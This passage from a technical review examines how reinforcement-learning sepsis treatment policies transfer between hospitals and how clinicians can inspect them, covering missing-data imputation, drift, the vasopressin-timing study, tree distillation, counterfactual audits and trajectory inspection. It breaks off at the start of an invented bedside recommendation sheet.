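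### Patients, responses, habits and measurements

If a new hospital differs only in how many patients are in each state, the best treatment for each state stays the same. But patients in the same state differ in ways the model doesn't record, and that mix can change too. Suppose 20% of the Boston patients in one state have a weak heart, which is not among the model's variables. With a large dose of fluid, 90% of patients without a weak heart survive, and 50% of those with one. With a small dose, the figures are 80% and 75%. The large dose is better on average in Boston (82% against 79%), so the policy recommends it. At a hospital where half of the patients in this state have weak hearts, the small dose is better (77.5% against 70%), but the policy still recommends the large one.

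Staff can compare their patients' ages, diagnoses and readings with those in the training data before they know any outcomes. In this example they would find no difference, because neither data set contains the factor that differs between the two hospitals.

Patients with the same readings may also respond differently to the same treatment. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, cite an African trial in which aggressive fluid treatment was associated with worse breathing and more deaths. They suggest that the benefit of early fluid depends partly on how closely a hospital can monitor patients. Checking the model's inputs would not reveal this difference. The earliest evidence comes one time step later, when staff can compare the patient's new state with the model's prediction. If the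 model predicts that 70% of patients will improve after a certain treatment and only 20 of the next 50 do, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, this comparison works only for treatments that local doctors already give, so it cannot test recommendations to give other treatments.

Differences in local treatment habits can also make a policy's Q-values wrong, in a less obvious way. A Q-value estimates what happens after a given treatment, so in theory it doesn't depend on what local doctors usually choose, but in practice a recorded dose comes with care that isn't recorded. If Boston doctors gave norepinephrine early mainly to patients whom a nurse was watching constantly, the Q-value for early norepinephrine includes the benefit of the nursing. A hospital can easily compare habits by running the policy on recent records and counting how often its doctors gave the recommended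 dose, but this doesn't show which habits the policy's estimates depend on.

A new hospital may measure different things, at different times or with different equipment. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) used American records from MIMIC-IV and then a database of 4,404 sepsis patients from Amsterdam. The Dutch data lacked carbon dioxide values, a score for earlier illnesses and two blood-clotting measures used in the main analysis. Missing columns are immediately obvious, but a column that means something different at the new hospital can go unnoticed for a long time. For example, one hospital's fluid total may include fluid given with medicines while another's excludes it.

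### A lactate nobody measured

Many systems fill a missing value with an average, which can change the recommended dose. In an invented example, a patient has a mean arterial pressure of 66 mm Hg and a heart rate of 104. Her lactate is 5.2 mmol/L, but nobody has measured it, so the system uses the training data average of 2.4.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model uses only these three variables and has two nearby states:

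| State | Pressure | Heart rate | Lactate | Recommended fluid in four hours | Recommended norepinephrine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 | 68 | 100 | 2.2 | 30 mL | none |
| 533 | 63 | 112 | 5.0 | 120 mL | 0.13 µg/kg/min |

The model divides each difference by that variable's standard deviation (10 for pressure, 20 for heart rate, 2 for lactate), squares the results and adds them up. With the true lactate, the patient's squared distance is 2.33 from the centre of state 208 and 0.26 from the centre of state 533, so she belongs in state 533. With the average lactate, the squared distances are 0.09 and 1.94, so the system puts her in state 208 and recommends no norepinephrine. She also looks like an unusually good match for the wrong state, because an average value is rarely far from the values of a common type of patient.

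A better system would calculate its recommendation for every plausible lactate value. Here the recommendation changes at about 3.7 mmol/L. A patient with low blood pressure could easily have a lactate above or below that, so the system should request a lactate test before it suggests a dose.

The right average also depends on the place. At a hospital that measures lactate only in patients who look seriously ill, a missing value suggests that the doctor wasn't worried. At one with a slow laboratory, it may be unrelated to how ill the patient is. A model trained at the first hospital can learn to treat missing lactate as a sign that the patient is less ill, which would be dangerous at the second.

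Neural networks also have this problem. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, changed only the lactate values in MIMIC-III patient records and recalculated the doses. As lactate rose, one network increased overall treatment by about 10%, while another cut it by about 15% before partly reversing the cut. If a missing lactate value were filled in too low, the first network would therefore give too little treatment and the second would give more.

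### From intensive care to the emergency department

Septic patients often arrive through the emergency department, where doctors make many of the first decisions about fluid. *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (Nauka et al., 2025) examined the AI Clinician for use in that setting and reported obstacles to moving it out of intensive care.

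Some obstacles to using the AI Clinician in an emergency department follow from its design. Patients have just arrived, so many of the model's 48 variables may not have been measured yet, and there are no earlier values to carry forward. The highest fluid level also has no upper limit, so the model cannot distinguish between 600 millilitres and the 2.4 litres that the guideline suggests for an 80-kilogram patient in shock, although choosing between them is one of the main decisions in the department.

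The training data are also selective. Patients who recover after their first litre of fluid may never reach intensive care, and many patients who do get there have already had a large amount. A policy trained on this group may learn that more fluid rarely helps, which could be true for patients who have had two litres but quite wrong for someone who has had none.

### Tests on other databases

In an early test of transfer between continents, Roggeveen and colleagues trained a neural network on MIMIC records and applied it to intensive-care patients in Amsterdam (*Transatlantic transferability of a new reinforcement learning model*, 2021). The two groups of patients differed markedly, and so did their doctors' treatment choices. Off-policy evaluation still gave the policy a higher value than the doctors' treatment in both places, but such an estimate cannot establish that Dutch patients would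 have lived longer under the policy.

Later tests have often avoided the hardest part of a move, which is that the new hospital must also treat patients with incomplete records. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment of sepsis* (2023) reports an estimated survival of 95.83% in an outside American database, but the test used 1,500 patients selected because they had fewer missing values. The AI Clinician's original test had also left out units with incomplete records.

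The more recent Amsterdam study kept only the variables that both databases had. It transferred a model that assigns rewards, then trained new treatment policies on the Dutch records. This can show whether the method works in a second country, but not whether a policy from Boston can be used there unchanged.

Ren and Liao ran their networks unchanged on patients from MIMIC-IV. They lowered the blood pressure in the records step by step, either alone or while raising heart rate and lactate, a combination that indicates a more dangerous kind of collapse. One network had learned to imitate doctors and used their earlier doses as inputs. Its vasopressor doses rose at about the same rate in both situations on MIMIC-III, but on MIMIC-IV it recommended less vasopressor in the more dangerous one. The other network, which combined imitation with conservative Q-learning and did not use earlier doses,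 recommended more.

Ren and Liao attribute the first network's behaviour to doctors who reduce vasopressors when a dying patient moves to comfort care. This is plausible, but the two networks differ in several ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. The results also come from a single training run of each network. MIMIC-IV covers the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III and some of the same years, so the change of setting was fairly mild. The test is still useful because a hospital can run it on its own patients before it knows any outcomes.

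### When to start vasopressin

A policy that makes one narrow decision should be easier to move than one that chooses both fluid and vasopressor doses. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examines only when to add vasopressin, a second drug that raises blood pressure, for patients already on norepinephrine. Its algorithm makes a yes-or-no decision every hour for up to 120 hours, using a few baseline characteristics and 14 measurements that change over time.

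The rule was learned from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested on 628 others from the same hospitals. It was then tested on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. These patients came from MIMIC-IV, eICU (a database covering many hospitals) and a hospital group in Pittsburgh.

| Outside data | Patients | Doctors gave vasopressin | Rule recommended it | Median norepinephrine dose when doctors started it (µg/kg/min) | Same, under the rule |
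|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 3,056 | 1,485 (49%) | 2,649 (87%) | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| eICU | 910 | 179 (20%) | 813 (89%) | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Pittsburgh | 6,251 | 1,522 (24%) | 5,422 (87%) | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Doctors in Boston gave vasopressin about twice as often as doctors in Pittsburgh, and at less than half the norepinephrine dose, but the rule recommended it for nearly nine in ten patients everywhere. Overall, the rule would have started vasopressin a median of four hours after the onset of shock, compared with five for the doctors.

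The adjusted odds of death in hospital were lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The rule also had a higher value than the doctors' decisions under weighted importance sampling. Kalimouttou and colleagues also tested a fixed rule of starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock and found no association with mortality. This slightly strengthens their case, because it suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect early use of the drug.

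The study is much stronger than a test on one database, but it still compares patients whose doctors chose different treatments for their own reasons. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, point out that it lacks information on antibiotics, bacterial cultures and whether doctors had removed the source of infection. A team that does all this promptly may also start vasopressin promptly. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association between following the rule and mortality if it were linked to each by a risk ratio of about 1.46. By the same formula, a ratio of about 1.27 would be enough to bring the upper end of the confidence interval to 1. Good early care could plausibly have an effect of that size.

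Several changes to the analysis also weakened the result. With two-hour steps, or with equal weight for each part of the reward, it was no longer statistically significant. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). When Kalimouttou and colleagues added hospital characteristics to the analysis of the Pittsburgh data, the odds ratio was 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01). They call this last result consistent with the main one. It points the same way, but its interval includes 1, so following the rule may make no difference.

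The reward may favour vasopressin for a reason other than survival. According to Murray and colleagues, the reward subtracts 20 points for a death and adds one for a reduction in norepinephrine, and these small rewards can add up over many hours. Twenty reductions would offset a death, before discounting. Vasopressin is known to reduce the need for norepinephrine, so an algorithm could gain points by starting it even if no additional patients survived.

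The outside databases may also include some patients who did not have septic shock. The Sepsis-3 definition of septic shock requires a lactate above 2 mmol/L, but the median recorded at the onset of shock was 1.9 in the California training data and 1.8 in MIMIC-IV. Some of these patients may have met the criterion at another time, but the figures support Murray and colleagues' objection that researchers cannot reliably identify septic shock in MIMIC-IV and eICU. The databases also list 57% of Pittsburgh patients as on a ventilator at the onset of shock, compared with 1% in MIMIC-IV. This gap probably reflects differences in how the databases record ventilation as well as in how ill the patients were. The 910 eICU patients came from 208 hospitals, an average of about four each, which is too few to show whether the rule suits any particular hospital.

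The simpler rules in the comparison were easy to beat. One added vasopressin only when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg per kilogram per minute. Murray and colleagues note that guidelines already mention adding it at 0.25 to 0.5, and they suggest 0.25 as a fairer comparison. If a fixed threshold of 0.25 did as well as the learned rule, a hospital could adopt that threshold without installing any software.

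Randomised trials make a large benefit from vasopressin less likely. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* describes VASST, a 778-patient trial in which adding vasopressin to norepinephrine did not improve overall survival. Among patients with less severe shock, 26.5% of those given vasopressin died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of those not given it. This is consistent with a rule that starts the drug early, but the evidence that its effect depends on severity is weak (p = 0.10 for the interaction). Murray and colleagues cite pooled trial results for vasopressin and similar drugs that give a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04).

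A trial of when to start vasopressin would settle more than a test on another database. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a trial in which whole hospitals start vasopressin either when the other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 µg of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute or when they reach 0.4 µg. The trial can show whether starting earlier saves lives, but it doesn't test the learned rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues write that bedside use would need randomised trials, and HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to implement the model in clinical settings before expanding it nationally.

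### Old records and new practice

A policy can become outdated even at the hospital whose data it was trained on. MIMIC-III's data end in 2012, four years before the publication of the Sepsis-3 definition that researchers use to select its patients. The latest version of MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2022, and eICU covers only 2014 and 2015.

Fluid treatment changed considerably over this time. As Nguyen and colleagues describe, early guidelines drew on a protocol with strict targets for blood pressure and circulation. Later trials found the protocol no better than usual care at the time, and guidelines then gave more weight to doctors' judgement. An estimated advantage over Boston doctors in 2005 therefore doesn't show an advantage over doctors in 2026. If doctors have already moved towards the policy's recommendations, much of the estimated improvement may already have happened, or the change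 may have failed to produce it.

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors in its data gave. Nguyen and colleagues cite a randomised trial in emergency patients that compared earlier vasopressors and less fluid with a more liberal use of fluid. Mortality was similar, and the researchers stopped the trial early because it was unlikely to show a difference. A trial of restricted fluid in intensive care also found no reduction in deaths. Neither trial rules out a benefit from choosing the right patients for each approach, as a learned policy is meant to do, but they make it unlikely that a general shift from fluid to vasopressors would save many lives.

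New treatment practices can also require new inputs. In the ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 trial, doctors gave extra fluid only to patients whose circulation improved in a bedside test. A policy trained on records without such tests cannot use the result, even when the doctor has it.

A policy that doctors follow changes the records used to train the next policy. Suppose that 1,000 patients a year are in a certain state and doctors give 600 of them treatment A and 400 treatment B. The hospital installs a policy that recommends A, and soon only 50 patients a year get B. If mortality is around 20%, the standard error of the estimated mortality under B rises from 2 percentage points to almost 6.

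Those 50 patients are also no longer typical. Their doctors overruled the policy, perhaps because the patients looked worse than their readings suggested, so more of them will probably die. When developers retrain the policy, B looks worse than before and A looks better by comparison, even if A never helped anyone. To avoid this, a hospital needs to record what the system recommended and why doctors overruled it. It could also withhold the advice in randomly chosen periods, so some records still show care without the policy.

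### Adapting a policy to a new hospital

Before using a policy, a hospital can run it in shadow mode on live data to find missing inputs and implausible doses. It may then want to retrain the policy, but a single hospital has few patients. An intensive-care unit with 400 sepsis patients a year and 13 steps per patient collects 5,200 steps a year. The AI Clinician has 750 states and 25 treatments, so this averages about 0.3 steps for each combination of state and treatment.

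Developers therefore have to combine local data with the original model. A standard statistical method does this for each transition probability:

$$\hat T(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s') + m\,T_{\mathrm{old}}(s' \mid s,a)}{n(s,a) + m}$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of local patients who received treatment $a$ in state $s$, and $n(s,a,s')$ is the number of them who moved to state $s'$. The original estimate has the same weight as data from $m$ local patients.

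In the earlier invented example, a moderate dose of fluid with a little norepinephrine led to the better of two states in 70% of cases and had a Q-value of about 61. The alternative, more fluid without norepinephrine, had a Q-value of about 50. Suppose only 8 of 20 patients at the new hospital reach the better state after the first treatment. With $m = 20$, the new estimate is 55%. If nothing else changes, the Q-value falls to about 52 and the recommendation stays the same. With any $m$ below 10, the alternative has the higher Q-value. Data from 20 patients are not enough to determine the right $m$, so the choice of drug depends largely on how much the developers trust the Boston data.

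Sepsis alarms have the same problem in a simpler form. *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models in the intensive care unit* trained an alarm on MIMIC-III and retrained it for Ruijin Hospital in China, because most patient characteristics differed significantly between the two datasets. Retraining a treatment policy also means facing all the difficulties of confounding and off-policy evaluation again, with fewer patients, as Pei's group found in Beijing.

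After installation, a hospital has to watch for drift, a gradual change that makes a model less accurate. Most of the evidence on drift also concerns alarms. Nguyen and colleagues cite a systematic review of 30 studies of sepsis prediction algorithms in real use. Many of the studies reported performance after installation poorly, and those that did report it often found a decline. Nguyen and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and recalibration, which means adjusting a model's outputs to match local outcomes. Developers can compare an alarm's predicted risks with later diagnoses, but they have no equivalent comparison for a recommended dose.

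A small rise in mortality can take years to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mortality from 16% to 18%, a hospital would need about 5,500 patients before the change and as many after it. At 400 patients a year, each period would last almost 14 years.

Inputs and agreement with doctors give much faster signals. A system can count missing values every day and check how far each patient is from the nearest state in the training data. COMPOSER, an alarm described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021), uses a similar check to detect unfamiliar patients and reduce false alarms. A treatment policy could likewise withhold its advice for such patients. But the distance check would not catch the patient with the missing lactate, because her filled-in value made her look familiar.

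If doctors normally give a dose close to the recommended one 58% of the time, a fall to 45% would be noticeable after a few hundred recommendations. The cause might be a new guideline, a broken laboratory feed, sicker patients or a few new doctors, and someone has to read individual cases to identify it. Even with that review, the fall in agreement doesn't show whether the doctors or the policy chose the better dose. Steady agreement doesn't show that the advice is still good either, because doctors who rely on it may keep following it after it is out of date.

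## What do clinicians need to inspect, and which methods show it?

Hospital logs can show that doctors are overruling a policy more often, but someone has to inspect the recommendations to find out why. Clinicians need to do this in two situations. Before the hospital uses the policy, a group of clinicians can spend weeks reviewing how it would treat all kinds of patients. At the bedside, a doctor may have a minute to decide whether the recommended dose suits the patient.

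An explanation that works in one situation often fails in the other. A ranking of the policy's most important variables is no use to the doctor with a minute to spare. Conversely, a thousand sensible-looking explanations of single doses can hide the fact that the policy gives too much fluid to almost everyone with kidney failure. Clinicians need the same six kinds of information in both situations, but in different forms:

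| What must be visible | Whole policy, before use | One recommendation, at the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their age | Which variables the policy uses, how it fills gaps and how old a value may be | This patient's values, the time of each measurement, and a mark on any value the system filled in |
| Goal | The reward, and how the advice changes under another reasonable reward | One line, such as "alive after 90 days" |
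| Similar patients who received the dose | The states in which doctors rarely gave the recommended dose | The number of such patients |
| Expected consequences | Whether simulated patients follow a believable course | What happened next to similar patients on this dose and on the usual one |
| Uncertainty | The types of patient with the least certain estimates | A range, and whether a newer measurement could change the dose |
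| Difference from usual care | Where the policy departs from doctors, in which direction and how far | The dose most doctors gave to similar patients |

The age of the inputs is the easiest thing to show. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* carries old measurements forward to fill gaps and gives its model the time since each one was taken. A hospital could print that time next to each value.

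The goal can be much harder to show. The AI Clinician's reward fits in one line, but the same preference study learns its reward from discharge summaries. A language model scores each summary from 1, for a patient who died after a rapid or possibly treatable decline, to 5, for a good recovery. A network then learns to assign a reward between −1 and 1 to every time step, so that patients with better scores get higher totals. Three clinicians checked the language model's scores on 150 summaries, in a study of 25,370 intensive-care stays. The learned reward may be closer to what patients want than survival alone, but reviewers can't read it from a formula and would have to look at the rewards the network assigns in actual cases.

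Forecasts of what a dose will do need particular caution. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports preliminary results in which information about doctors' actions did not significantly improve predictions of how a septic patient's severity would change. If a model predicts about as well without treatment data, the difference between its forecasts for two doses is weak evidence of how their effects differ. Showing the forecasts as diverging curves could make that evidence look far stronger than it is.

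Most studies report a single agreement rate to show how a policy differs from usual care. Wanjari adds the probability that the policy would choose the doctor's treatment, and a measure of how far the policy's probabilities are from the doctors'. Wanjari interprets a low probability as a sign that the doctor's action was poor by the policy's standards, but it could equally mean that the doctor had information missing from the policy's inputs. The agreement rate also leaves out the size of disagreements. A policy that differs from doctors by one dose level in 30% of steps has the same rate as one that differs by four levels in 30%.

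### A tree that copies a network

The AI Clinician is a table, so clinicians could in principle read all of it, but each of its 750 states is described by 48 variables, for a total of 36,000 numbers. A neural network is even harder to inspect because it has no rows to read. Distillation replaces the network with a decision tree, in which a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is mean arterial pressure below 62?", leads to a treatment.

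To build the tree, researchers run the network on many recorded patient states and note which treatment it recommends. An algorithm then searches for the variable and threshold that best separate states with different recommendations, and repeats the search within each branch. Fidelity is the share of states in which the tree $T$ and the network's policy $\pi$ choose the same treatment:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,T(s_i)=\pi(s_i)\,\big]$$

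Lan, Yu and Charles, in *From Black Box to Bedside* (2025), trained Q-networks on MIMIC-III and distilled them into shallow trees with a fidelity of at least 0.998. They report that agreement with clinicians rose from 0.231 to 0.906. This rise happened before distillation and came from a behaviour-cloning term in the network's training, which penalises the network for departing from what doctors did. If fidelity and agreement were measured on the same patient states, a tree with a fidelity of 0.998 can change the agreement rate by at most 0.002.

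The agreement rate therefore measures how well the cloning term made the policy match doctors' decisions. Lan and colleagues also report that the policy's estimated value did not fall. That comparison is weak evidence, because very few patients' records can match a policy that agrees with doctors in only 23% of steps.

High fidelity can also be easier to achieve than it sounds. If a cloned network recommends no vasopressor and little fluid in 90% of steps, a tree with no splits that always gives this recommendation has a fidelity of 0.90. Even a tree with a fidelity of 0.998 disagrees with the network in 100 of 50,000 steps, and all 100 could involve patients in severe shock. Clinicians should therefore see fidelity separately for each dose level and for the sickest patients.

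*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) builds the tree to maximise cumulative reward instead of the number of choices that match the neural policy, so an error with serious consequences counts for more than a harmless one. In sepsis, however, those consequences are estimated from the records, and the estimates are least reliable for rare treatments.

Distillation does give reviewers rules they can criticise. An intensive-care doctor who reads "pressure below 60, no earlier vasopressor: give none" will object immediately. If a shallow tree copies the network this well, a hospital could use the tree and discard the network. The path through the tree would then be the exact reason for each dose, though it wouldn't show whether the dose was any good. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) explains policies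 with a model checker, which analyses the states a policy can lead to.

### Which readings mattered

Feature importance ranks variables by how much a model relies on them. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* uses XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and scores each variable by how much the splits on it improve the prediction. Oxygen saturation scores highest, at 911, followed by platelets at 732 and mean arterial pressure at 240. A column of random numbers, added as a check, scores 0.93.

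The XGBoost model behind this ranking predicts which of four treatments doctors gave, and the study uses the ranking to check its data preparation, so the ranking does not describe the treatment policy. A reviewer should still follow up on ethnicity, which scores 117, above systolic blood pressure at 105. The ranking shows neither the direction of an effect nor its cause, so it cannot show whether doctors treated some groups differently, whether the groups arrived with different illnesses, or whether ethnicity stands in for the hospital. Systolic and mean pressure also carry much of the same information, so their individual scores are partly arbitrary.

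Attention weights can be inspected for a single patient, but they don't show how a variable affected the dose. The policy network in this study gives each variable a weight before processing it, and a plot for one patient shows the heaviest weight on mean arterial pressure while the pressure was low. A doctor wants to know whether the dose would have been different if the pressure had been higher, and the plot doesn't show that, because later layers can amplify, reverse or ignore a heavily weighted variable.

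The study's final recommendation comes from three models: XGBoost, TabNet and a reinforcement-learning policy. If XGBoost or TabNet predicts fluid or a vasopressor with enough confidence, that treatment overrides the policy's choice. In those cases, the attention plot explains a model that did not choose the treatment.

### A reason written after the dose

To explain each recommendation, the same system combines the chosen treatment with information about the patient's condition, retrieves related passages from a sepsis knowledge base, and prompts a language model to write a rationale. In one of two published examples, the rationale for vasopressor treatment is persistent low blood pressure and raised lactate.

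A doctor would find that convincing, and it may be good medicine, but the language model is given the treatment without the calculation that produced it. It would probably justify a different treatment just as fluently. The study describes the rationales as clinically sound but reports no test of whether they match what drove the recommendation. It also reports running the language model at a temperature of 4.7. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are, and it is usually set around 1 or lower. Unless 4.7 is a misprint, the model could give a different reason each time it is run on the same patient.

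Suppose a network has learned mainly to repeat the previous dose. A patient has a mean arterial pressure of 58 mm Hg and a lactate of 4.1 mmol/L, and is on norepinephrine at 0.10 µg per kilogram per minute. The network recommends 0.10 again, and the language model writes that low pressure and high lactate justify continuing. This describes the patient correctly, but the network still recommends 0.10 if someone changes the pressure in the input to 80 and the lactate to 1.2. A doctor who has read the rationale will wrongly expect the recommended dose to fall as the patient recovers.

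*ClinSDT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) produces text before choosing a dose. Fixed rules turn the measurements into three short descriptions of the patient's overall condition, response to the last treatment and current risks. A language model converts each description into 896 numbers, which the policy network uses along with the measurements to choose the dose. Because the text can affect the recommendation, reviewers could change a description and see whether the dose changes. Reading the descriptions shows only what the network received, not how it used them. *Delphi* (Tao, Qin and colleagues) combines a network with symbolic reasoning and aims to explain why a treatment suits the patient, why it is safe and why the system chose it.

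### Raise the lactate, watch the dose

Changing an input and recalculating the dose tests an explanation directly, without access to the model's internals. Ren and Liao's Counterfactual Clinical Audit applies this idea to a whole policy. They are due to present it at the American Medical Informatics Association's annual symposium in November 2026.

The lactate test takes the patients in the MIMIC-III test set and replaces every lactate value in a 24-hour window with the same number. It repeats this for 15 values, from two standard deviations below the average to five above, and leaves all other inputs unchanged. At each lactate level $\ell$, it averages the size of the recommended treatment over all $N$ patient histories:

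$$\bar A(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{f_i(\ell)^2 + v_i(\ell)^2}$$

Here $f_i$ and $v_i$ are the recommended doses of fluid and vasopressor. A rank correlation summarises the 15 results. It is +1 if treatment increases with every rise in lactate and −1 if it decreases with every rise. Guidelines recommend using lactate to guide treatment in septic shock, so Ren and Liao count a negative correlation as a failure.

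The network that combined imitation with conservative Q-learning scored +1.00. The network that only imitated doctors, and received their earlier doses as input, scored −0.67. An ordinary comparison would have favored the second network, because its error in predicting doctors' doses was lower (0.0098 versus 0.0742) and its fitted Q value was higher (65.29 versus 63.43). This is the audit's most useful result because it reveals a fault that those two standard scores did not show.

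Ren and Liao describe the fault as the network lowering vasopressors as lactate rises. The lactate test does not fully establish this, because it combines fluid with vasopressors and the fall could come from either. Their test on MIMIC-IV provides better evidence, because the same network gave smaller vasopressor doses when low blood pressure came with a fast heart rate and high lactate.

Ren and Liao call the fault "toxic mimicry" and attribute it to dying patients, who often have very high lactate and whose vasopressors are stopped when doctors turn to comfort care. The MIMIC data they used doesn't label such decisions, so they could only infer this cause. Their data preparation follows that of the AI Clinician, whose team tried to exclude patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and report in *Trajectory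 Inspection* that this filter removes patients only if they had received vasopressors, were off them when the data ended, and died within the next 24 hours. Many other patients whose treatment was withdrawn may remain in the data, but retraining the network on records with known treatment goals would test the explanation much better.

The audit has its own weaknesses. It measures percentage changes from a lactate value two standard deviations below the average, which may be negative because lactate values are skewed. At the high end, a patient with extreme lactate but otherwise unchanged readings may resemble nobody in the data. The audit is also not very demanding. The network with the perfect score increased treatment by only about 10% over the whole lactate range, and nobody knows whether that is enough.

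Another part of the audit adds random noise to creatinine, a measure of kidney function, and penalises networks whose doses change. The imitation network was more sensitive, at 0.060 compared with 0.032 on average over five training runs. But failing kidneys can affect how much fluid a patient tolerates, so some response to creatinine may be reasonable. Ren and Liao treat the audit as a safety screen and say that policies that pass it still need clinical testing.

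### Reading the cases that look wrong

Trajectory inspection can reveal faults that an audit would miss because no one thought to test for them. Clinicians review strange cases and try to identify what is wrong with them. Ji and colleagues select these cases from 20,090 MIMIC-III admissions in two ways. They look for states in which the policy recommends much more treatment than usual and doctors made the same choice at most 1% of the time. They also simulate five courses under the policy for each test patient and pick patients whose simulated outcomes are much better than their actual outcomes. Clinicians then compare the simulated courses with the patient's full medical notes.

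The first example is a patient who had come to intensive care after heart bypass surgery. Her readings were mostly normal. For patients in this state, doctors most often gave 30 millilitres of fluid, about enough to keep the drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and 0.13 µg of vasopressor per kilogram per minute. Doctors had chosen that treatment in six of the 632 times the state occurred in the training data. The patient's notes record signs of fluid in her lungs, and her doctors were using drugs to remove fluid, so the recommended treatment could have harmed her.

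In most of the five simulations, the patient left intensive care while still on vasopressors, which clinicians would not normally allow. Her simulated blood pressure also barely changed in the step after she received the drug, although vasopressors act within half an hour.

The second patient had advanced lung cancer and died after he, his family and his doctors agreed to stop aggressive treatment. In all five simulations, he received little fluid or vasopressor and was alive after 90 days. The model had no information about the cancer that caused his death.

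Two cases are weak evidence, so Ji and colleagues looked for the causes in the whole data set. The recommendation for the first patient came from a small sample. All six patients who had received the large doses survived, compared with 148 of 161 who received the usual treatment, so the model recommended the large doses. If the true survival rate were 92% under both treatments, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time.

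In the 100 states where doctors were least likely to choose the policy's treatment, they chose it an average of 6.4 times per state. Doctors' most common choice in 99 of these states included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87, and a large dose in 49. The 100 states account for 26% of all steps in the training data. The AI Clinician's tendency to recommend vasopressors, one of the main findings of 2018, may therefore be partly due to small samples, if the rebuilt version behaves like the original.

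The early discharges came instead from how the data were prepared. The data stop after 20 steps, and preprocessing adds an artificial final step to survival or death for everyone still in intensive care. The model therefore learns that a very sick patient may leave at any moment. Komorowski and colleagues had found that the average length of simulated histories matched the records almost perfectly, but Ji and colleagues point out that the averages can match despite this fault. In the records, lengths of stay peak at an intermediate value, while in the simulations the shortest stays are the most common.

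Among training patients who were discharged and survived, 4.9% were recorded as being on a vasopressor in their last step. Under the policy, the figure for simulated patients was 52.8%. The four-hour steps probably contribute, because each step records the highest dose even if the drug was stopped soon after the step began.

Trajectory inspection was the only method here that found faults nobody had specified in advance. It depends heavily on the notes, because the model's variables included neither the surgery nor the cancer. Reviewers also know how each stay ended, which makes aggressive treatment of a patient who recovered look more foolish than it might have seemed at the time. Hiding the later notes during a first reading would make the review fairer.

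### Where doctors disagree

Clinicians can't read hundreds of states with this much care, so *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reduces the policy to the situations in which doctors make different choices. The study covers low blood pressure in intensive care generally, not only sepsis, and uses 15,653 stays from MIMIC-III.

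The method first fits a measure of similarity between patients, based on 123 variables, to match doctors' judgement. It then looks for groups of similar patients with a mean arterial pressure below 65 in which at least two treatments were each given to more than ten patients. This reduces 102,844 time points to 19 "decision regions". Within these regions, the policy chooses no treatment, fluid, a vasopressor, or both. Everywhere else it follows usual practice. Because the policy so rarely departs from what doctors do, its effective sample size is still 705 to 785, depending on the reward, compared with 1,000 for the doctors' own policy.

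A clinician can see all 19 recommendations on one page, next to the average readings in each region and the doctors' choices. Zhang and colleagues also show the policies learned from three different rewards, so a clinician can see how the reward changes the recommendations. In region 2, for example, blood pressure is slightly low but most other readings are unremarkable. The policy rewarded for raising blood pressure recommends a vasopressor with or without fluid, as doctors tend to do, while the two policies with mortality-based rewards recommend no treatment.

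Other recommendations look doubtful. Patients in region 6 have already had a lot of fluid and vasopressor and need a high concentration of oxygen. Doctors often hold back fluid from such patients in case it enters the lungs, but the policy recommends both fluid and vasopressor. In regions 17 and 18, where blood pressure is lowest, two of the three policies recommend neither. Zhang and colleagues suggest that treatment made little difference to patients this ill. Some of these patients may also have been receiving comfort care, in which case the policy could have the fault that Ren and Liao describe.

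Overall, the policies recommend vasopressors in fewer regions than doctors do (7 or 8, compared with 10). The AI Clinician, which learned from the same database, recommended them more often than doctors did. The studies differ in their patients, treatments and rewards, but their opposite results are a good reason not to treat either result as an established finding about the drugs.

The policy gains this clarity by leaving out detail, since it specifies whether to give a vasopressor but not how much. Ten patients are also very few for estimating mortality. Doctors who seem to disagree about similar patients may be responding to differences that none of the 123 variables captures.

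### A recommendation sheet

The following sheet shows how the six items could look at the bedside. The patient and all the numbers are invented. He is 71, weighs 74 kilograms and has an abdominal infection. It is 4 p.m. The policy is a table of states, like the AI Clinician's. If the policy were a neural network, the system could count the most similar recorded patients instead.

| | |
|---|---|
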